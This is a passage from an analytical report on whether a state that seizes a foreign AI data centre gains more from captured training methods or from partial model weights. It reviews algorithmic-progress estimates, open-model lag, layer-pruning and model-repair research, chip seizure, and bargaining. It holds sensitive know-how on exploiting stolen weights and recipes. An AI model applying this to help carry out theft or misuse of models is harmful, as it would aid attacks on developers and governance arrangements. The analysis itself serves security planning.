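where C is a model's capability, F its training computation, k the gain from extra computation and b the quality of its methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

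exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the second generation alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using the third gives 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, reports the fastest rates. For each of several scores on a public index, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with successively less training computation. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year at the median and 57-fold by a weighted average, with results for single scores ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The method can overstate progress if the first model to reach a score was inefficient. At one score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 with far less computation about a week later, though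 nobody had improved training methods that much in a week.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 20-fold as its own estimate of the yearly decline in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic objected in the comments that newer models are better prepared for the tests and do more computation when answering. The critic still forecast that the training compute needed to reach one score would fall 13-fold over the following year.

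Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reviewed these estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The review's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor r | Duration of a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to the computation of 2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
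| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10 | 1.0 year |
| MIRI, median | Least computation used to reach each score | 16 | 0.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57 | 0.6 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures describe how cheaply a follower can match an existing leading model. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their 2025 study. Epoch AI also attributes much of the measured progress to better data, which some of the lower estimates hardly capture.

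A state that wants to build a model as good as the seized one should use a catch-up rate, because its competitors can distil too. The slower rates are more suitable for methods that would take the state beyond any existing model.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models without various improvements from the past decade. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer, which most current language models use. This gain grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI.

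Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level they use for 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Developers with large clusters have therefore gained much more from new methods than those with small ones.

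*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this effect:

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training computation. Suppose that a state has T = 4 and methods of quality 10, so that C is 16. Capturing methods of quality 100 leaves C at 16, because the state lacks the computation to use them. With T = 50, the same methods would raise C from 500 to 2,500.

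A less extreme assumption is that the multiplier grows as a power of computation. If a recipe is worth a factor of 10 at 10²⁶ operations and the exponent is 0.2, it is worth a factor of 4 at 10²⁴ and 1.6 at 10²². Public methods would also improve more slowly at these smaller scales, so the state's lead might last just as long while saving much less computation.

These experiments were far smaller than any training run a state would attempt. One of DeepSeek's chips could do 10¹⁶ operations in half a minute, and a thousand of them could do 2.7 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. That is more than the 2023 level, so even a state with a modest cluster would get nearly all of the older gains. It is unknown whether it would get the newest ones, which companies developed for runs a hundred times larger. Epoch AI also points out that the LSTM measurements stop below 10¹⁷ operations, so extrapolating them to 2023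 means extending them by about five orders of magnitude.

Scale also affects how easily outsiders can rediscover a method. Gundlach and colleagues note that an important improvement may look modest in small tests. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A captured recipe would show the state which ideas the owner trusted in a full-sized run, which developers without large clusters would struggle to find out. Methods that can only be judged at large scale probably stay private the longest, but they are also the least useful to a state with few chips.

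### How quickly others have caught up

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough idea of what is public. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

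Other comparisons suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, which developers cannot prepare for, as on public ones. Closed companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. An open model that matches an older closed model still trails the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

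Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, is the clearest case of a single method spreading. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Two months later, in November, DeepSeek showed a small preview model that *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article, described as comparable. The full DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025 (Live Science, *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*, 2025), four months after o1-preview. Lockwood's *DeepSeek-R1* counts only one month because it measures from the later version of o1 with which DeepSeek compared its model.

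R1 did not match o1-preview on every test. It fell slightly short on the one used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of 2026 for it. Open models had taken longer to match GPT-4, more than a year.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although the models cost more to run. At r = 6, the formula predicts that a tenfold advantage would last 15 months. The actual interval was only four months, because a single method can spread all at once, while r averages over many methods. But the four months exclude the time between OpenAI's first successful use of the method and its release of a product. If that time was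 six months, the private lead was ten months, and a state that had seized a site early in that period would have had most of that lead.

### How methods spread

DeepSeek released R1's weights along with its paper on the training, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that the company allowed others to train new models on R1's answers. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

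Methods also spread when engineers take what they remember to new employers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of leaks in conference talks. A method may reach several competing companies this way without becoming public. A host state whose own companies rarely hire from the leading developers would then learn of it later than those competitors, and would gain more from a seizure than the public lag suggests.

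Distillation spreads abilities more than methods. Scientific American mentions press reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's o1 did not display its reasoning steps, so such outputs would have helped with answers more than with reasoning. Distillation can also save a great deal of computation. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of a larger model's ability and took 3% as much computation to train.

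### Why a lag in scores may hide a larger lag in methods

Suppose that a follower matches one of the owner's models L years after its release, using s times as much computation, and that distillation is worth a factor of d. The owner's advantage in methods is then

G = rᴸ · s · d

If r is 6, the lag is four months, computation is equal and distillation gives a threefold gain, then G is 5.5. Public methods improving at rate r would need 11 months to catch up, although the scores are only four months apart.

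The calculation can also favour the follower. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. With r = 6, these numbers give G = 0.2 · d. Moonshot's methods were therefore at least as good as OpenAI's unless distillation was worth a factor of about 5. DistilBERT shows that such a gain is possible, so the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the methods had spread.

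Allowing for secret development, private tests and distillation, most methods seem more likely to stay ahead of public knowledge for six months to a year than for the two years or more that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Some will stay ahead much longer, especially those that only work at large scale.

### How captured weights and methods age

The state gets the weights and the training recipe as they stood on the day of the seizure, while the owner keeps developing both. At recent rates, anyone could download a model as good as the seized one within about four to eight months after the owner released its own version. If the owner had not finished training, the state would have extra time before that release but a less capable model. A state with the complete weights could keep them ahead of public models for longer by training them further with newer public methods.

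A recipe can keep saving computation in later runs, but it saves less each time. Suppose the state does one run a year, each of 10²⁵ operations, starting immediately, with G = 10, r = 6 and q = 0.5. The table shows how much computation a competitor with only public methods would need to match each run.

| Run | Remaining advantage | Computation a competitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| At the seizure | 10 | 10 × 10²⁵ |
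| One year later | 4.1 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Two years later | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Three years later | None | No more than the state |

The recipe saves the state about 13 × 10²⁵ operations in all, and 70% of that comes from the first run. The earlier formula for savings over n runs assumed a constant multiplier, so it overstates the value of later runs. If public developers rediscovered only captured methods (q = 1), the first run would account for 93% of the savings. A state that took a year to prepare would miss most of the benefit, and the owner would by then be using better methods.

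### Dated records

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by keeping dated records of their methods. Each record would give the date the company first used the method in a full-sized run, the compute multiplier and the scale at which the company measured it. It would also include the date a competitor first used the same method and whether the competitor invented it independently, read about it, hired someone who knew it or copied outputs. An auditor with access to several companies could match the records and publish only the intervals between first uses, without describing the methods.

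The auditor would have to include methods that nobody had matched yet, because omitting them would understate the lead. Suppose competitors matched six of ten methods after 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 months, and the other four were still secret after 18. The median is 5.5 months for the six, but 10 months for all ten. Public examples such as o1 and R1 have the same bias, because outsiders can only time methods that have already spread.

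## Know-how and partial weights compared for states with little and much compute

A captured recipe seems likely to stay ahead of public methods for six months to a year, so a state has about that long to benefit from it. The state could use complete weights immediately. If it has only some of the layers, it must rebuild the rest of the model or train a smaller one from the layers it has. Both require chips, data and working code.

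### When the site holds a full copy

In an ordinary data-parallel run, each site has all of the weights, so a state that seizes one can run the model as it stood that day. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the state had 5,000 chips and each sustained 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of what it might sustain in training, they would together generate a million tokens a second, or 86 billion a day. A state that could never have trained the model could still use it widely, although a model seized in the middle of pretraining would not yet behave like an assistant.

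### What happens when layers are missing

Each layer of a language model takes a list of numbers x, calculates a correction f(x) and passes on the sum:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

If engineers delete layer l, they can pass x(l) straight to the next layer. The program still runs, but every later layer receives numbers it was not trained on.

The damage from a missing layer depends heavily on which layer it is. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, deleted single layers from several open models. Deleting layer 16 of the OLMo model reduced its accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. That layer barely changed the numbers passing through it, but later layers amplified the small change. When the researchers measured each layer's effect first and removed the least useful ones, a version of Llama 3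 still scored above 75% on a reasoning test without 22% of its layers.

Retraining can help repair a model with missing layers, but only up to a limit. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that models kept most of their ability until they had lost between 20% and 55% of their layers, depending on the model, and then fell to the level of random guessing. A brief retraining moved that point only slightly. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), fine-tuning partly restored a model that had lost 37.5% of its layers, but the improvement levelled off once 40.6% were gone. Below such limits, repair can take very little training. *LaCo* (2024) describes shrinking a 7-billion-parameter model and recovering much of the lost performance with a billion tokens of training, compared with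 the 500 billion or more needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch.

These researchers were pruning, so they chose layers whose removal would do little harm. A state that seizes a site gets whichever layers the owner had placed there. If the owner had split the model between three countries, the state would lack about two-thirds of the layers, which is more than any of these models could lose and still work. If the state had seized the middle third, it would also lack the parts that take in text and produce it.

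### What it costs to complete a model

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, studied this problem directly. They worked at DeepMind and wanted to know whether several parties could each hold part of a model so that none could use it without the others. They measured how hard a model is to complete as

H = E[C′ / C]

where C is the number of steps the original training took to reach a given performance, and C′ is the number needed to reach it again after part of the model has been lost, by the fastest method available. E stands for the average over repeated attempts. If H is close to 1, the surviving part saves almost nothing.

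Martic and colleagues trained a network, reset one layer or block to random values, and then retrained the network on all of the original data. Two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, needed about 40% of the original training to regain their full performance, and often much less to reach lower levels. The amount of retraining depended on the type and position of the missing parameters, and hardly at all on their number. Retraining the whole network usually worked better than training only the missing part, so a state would need enough chips to train the full model. Martic and colleagues warned that faster methods probably exist, which would make the 40% figure too high. For a seizure, it could just as easily be too low, because their networks were small and lost only one part at a time.

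A cheaper method exists for models that lose one stage in the middle. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, refilled the missing stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side,

W(i) = (a · W(i−1) + b · W(i+1)) / (a + b)

where a and b are the squared sizes of the neighbours' latest gradients, and then continued training. This worked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It requires both neighbours, so a state with one site out of three could not use it. The owner could try it after losing the middle site, if it had no saved copy of those layers.

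A full set of layers forms a working model only if the layers match. In the tests for *Unextractable Protocol Models*, retraining a billion-parameter model joined from mismatched stages took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Pluralis Research, the company that developed the method, wants to sell access to models divided in this way, so it benefits from showing that the pieces are hard to reuse. The result also suggests that a state could not simply attach captured middle layers to the first and last layers of a downloaded model, because layers from separately trained models represent text differently and would probably fit together just as badly.

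### Building a smaller model from captured layers

A state could use the layers as the starting point for a smaller model instead of restoring the owner's model. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this saves. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers on 200 billion tokens, kept 16 of the layers and trained these on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same smaller size from random weights.

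| Starting point of the 16-layer model | Training tokens | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 50 billion | 60.7% |
| Layers from the larger model | 50 billion | 64.4% |
| Random weights | 250 billion | 66.2% |

If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of the data, the model with random weights would have needed about 150 billion tokens to reach 64.4%. The old layers therefore saved about 100 billion tokens, or two-thirds of the training the smaller model would otherwise have needed. Because the smaller model uses less computation per token, the saving equals about 28% of the computation used to train the original model.

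The benefit was much smaller when Xu and colleagues kept only 8 layers, and it nearly vanished with 2. A third of the model would be about 11 layers. The benefit also shrank as training went on, and their longest runs used 500 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a frontier model needs. They chose the consecutive layers whose removal did the least harm and kept the parts that take in and produce text, so a state with an arbitrary third would probably do worse.

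Slices of every layer may be more useful than a few whole layers. When Xu and colleagues instead kept all 32 layers but made each one narrower, accuracy after training on 50 billion tokens was 66.3%, compared with 59.9% when training started from random weights. An owner that splits each layer between countries might therefore give each host state more of a head start than one that places whole layers in each country. However, the researchers had again kept the most active parts of each layer.

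Nobody has published a test in which a team receives an arbitrary third of a large language model and tries to use it. Related experiments suggest that the fragment would save at most a modest share of a new training run, and perhaps nothing.

### What developers spend on research and on final runs

Developers' budgets offer one clue to the relative value of know-how and weights. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

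| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are less certain because they come from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The share for final runs would have been 12% if it had counted only the $1 billion, and 8% if it had assumed three years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose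 training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%.

The split may have changed since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its total for 2024.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3's final run likewise excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", in the company's words (quoted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues). An ablation is a test run that changes one choice to measure its effect. The figure is therefore what repeating the run would cost someone who already knows what to do.

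The owner's spending is a poor measure of what a state gains by seizing a site. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computation as on final runs, but that doesn't make the recipe worth nine times as much as the weights. Much of the research budget went on ideas that failed or on models unrelated to the seized run. A state would not have repeated all those experiments, because it could have learned many of the results from publications or from the behaviour of released models. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. For this reason, they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, so the evidence is weak.

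The cost of a final run is just as misleading a measure of the value of partial weights. If a run costs $500 million, a third of the layers represents about $167 million of that, but a state that can't complete the model gets no use from that spending. The value to the captor depends on how much sooner it can do something it wants to do.

### A calculation for two states

Suppose that each of two states wants a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train with the methods it already has. One state has 5,000 chips and the other 200,000, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If C is the computation, N the number of chips and s the speed of each, training takes

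T = (1 − w) · C / (k · N · s)

where k is the recipe's compute multiplier and w is the share of the run that partial weights save. The table assumes that the recipe is worth a factor of 3 and that the partial weights save 20%. Nobody has measured either figure for a real seizure, and the experiments on smaller models suggest that 20% is generous for a third of the layers.

| What the state captured | With 5,000 chips | With 200,000 chips |
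|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 7.9 years | 72 days |
| Partial weights | 6.3 years | 58 days |
| Recipe | 2.6 years | 24 days |
| Both | 2.1 years | 19 days |

The recipe saves the smaller state more than five years. But even with both the recipe and the partial weights, the run would take two years, and by then public methods would have overtaken the recipe. The state would do better to plan a run it could finish. Its chips can do 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 180 days. The recipe would make these equivalent to 9.3 × 10²⁵, less than a fifth of the state's target, and its threefold gain might be smaller in such a small run. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the state could probably download a better model than any it could train.

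A shorter time saving can be worth much more than a longer one. The recipe saves the larger state only 48 days, but that state ends up with the model it wanted. It could instead train for the full 72 days and get a result that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with its old methods.

Partial weights save more than the recipe in a single run if

w > 1 − 1/k

With k = 3, the partial weights would have to save more than 67% of the run to help more than the recipe, which is implausible for a third of the layers. But a state with many chips and skilled researchers may already know most of the recipe. If k is only 1.2 for such a state, the recipe saves 12 days and the partial weights save 14. The recipe would not regain its advantage in later runs, because at the rates assumed earlier a 1.2-fold lead would last less than three months.

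### Why each can make the other more useful

The 20% saving applies only if the state can retrain the model. Martic and colleagues gave the retraining program the complete original dataset. When they repeated the exercise with a game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning, it recovered much more easily if they also kept its record of past play. A host state with the weights but none of the owner's data would have to find substitute data.

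The training settings also matter. Xu and colleagues tried five learning rates for each model, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, because retraining at a badly chosen rate can erase what the layers had learned. A state with the owner's logs would know roughly which settings to start with. It would also need code that could run a model with some of its layers missing, and engineers able to adapt that code. Losing the optimizer state would add little to the compute needed.

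Weights can also add to a state's know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. Most layers of a language model have the same design, so a state could infer much of the architecture from a third of them, even without the configuration files.

This does not guarantee that the two are worth more together than separately. The recipe shortens the run, which leaves less time for the weights to save. If the weights save 20% with or without the recipe, they save the larger state 14 days on their own but only 5 days when it also has the recipe. They are worth more with the recipe only if

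w₁ > k · w₀

where w₀ is the share they save without the recipe and w₁ the share they save with it. Suppose that the weights save 5% of the run when the state has to guess the data and settings, and 30% when it has the owner's. They would then save 3.6 days on their own and 7.2 days in combination with the recipe. The condition seems most likely to hold for badly incomplete models, which a state could hardly repair without the owner's data and settings.

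### Whether the seized chips would still work

The machines at the site could change the result more than either the recipe or the partial weights. If the state with 5,000 chips seized 50,000 more and got all of them working, the run would take 263 days instead of 7.9 years, or 88 days with the recipe. If only half of the seized chips worked, it would take 482 days, or 161 with the recipe. The seized chips would also make the recipe valuable to the state, which would have found it nearly useless before.

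No public example shows how long such chips would keep working without the owner. Much of the software for Nvidia's chips is available to anyone, so the state could erase the machines and install its own. Chips an owner designed for itself may depend on software that outsiders can't get. In both cases, the owner might remotely lock the machines or damage their firmware, the built-in software that starts them. The state could prevent this by cutting the machines' outside connection first, but that would stop them if the owner had set them to require regular permission from abroad.

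The host state would also need spare parts, which the manufacturer's government could block. But at the 1% monthly failure rate assumed earlier, most of the chips would still be running after several years. The greater risk is in the first few hours, when the owner still has access to the machines and the state does not yet control them. If the machines are still unlocked after that, the state could probably use most of them for at least one large training run.

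### Bargaining and selling

A state that seizes a site to gain leverage over the owner can get more of it from partial weights than from know-how, because the owner can't run its model without the missing layers. If the owner has no other copy, it should pay at most the cost of replacing them plus the cost of the delay. If the original run cost $1 billion and the repair takes 40% as much training, replacing them would cost $400 million. An owner that saves checkpoints at home has much less to lose. If the same run takes 90 days and the latest checkpoint is a week old, repeating the lost week would cost about $78 million, though the owner would also need to find other chips.

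The design of a joint project can remove this leverage. In Forethought's proposal, two-thirds of the founders can unlock the stored weights, so one founder that withheld its part could not stop the rest. Simply splitting the weights by layer gives every host state a veto unless someone else has a copy of its layers.

Know-how is harder to trade back to the owner, because the owner could never be sure that the state had not kept a copy of the files. The state could threaten to publish them, but it could still publish them after being paid.

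Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a state with few chips might prefer to sell a stolen recipe to a richer state. A recipe suits such a sale because the buyer can use it with its own chips and data, while few buyers would want a third of a model's layers. But buyers can't judge the value of information until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. The seller could let the buyer test a small part of the code first, or demonstrate a model trained with the recipe.

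### How the ranking changes

The table shows whether know-how or weights would be worth more to different states, leaving aside the seized chips. For a state with an incomplete model, know-how is usually worth more. "Reversed" marks the cells where weights are worth more.

| Weights held | Chips owned | Expertise | Using a model now | Building later models | Bargaining with the owner | Selling to a richer state |
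|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Few | Low | Weights (reversed) | Weights, by adapting the model (reversed) | Either, by threatening to publish | Weights if the buyer is far behind (reversed), know-how if it is close to the frontier |
| All | Many | High | Weights, if better than its own model (reversed) | Know-how | Either, by threatening to publish | Unlikely to find a richer buyer |
| One-third | Few | Low | Neither | Know-how, but its runs would be small | Weights, if the owner has no copy (reversed) | Know-how |
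| One-third | Many | Low | Neither | Know-how, if it can find engineers | Weights, if the owner has no copy (reversed) | Know-how |
| One-third | Many | High | Neither | Weights, if it already knows most of the recipe (reversed) | Weights, if the owner has no copy (reversed) | Unlikely to find a richer buyer |

Seizing the chips could move a state from "few" to "many" in a day. Its expertise would change more slowly, so the state would most resemble the one in the fourth row, which gains the most from a recipe but is least prepared to use it.

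The table also assumes that each state acts alone. If three states each held a third of the layers from the same moment in training, they could combine them into a complete model without retraining. A state that already had two thirds would value the last third almost as much as the whole model. An owner that splits a model between countries therefore relies on their governments not to cooperate.
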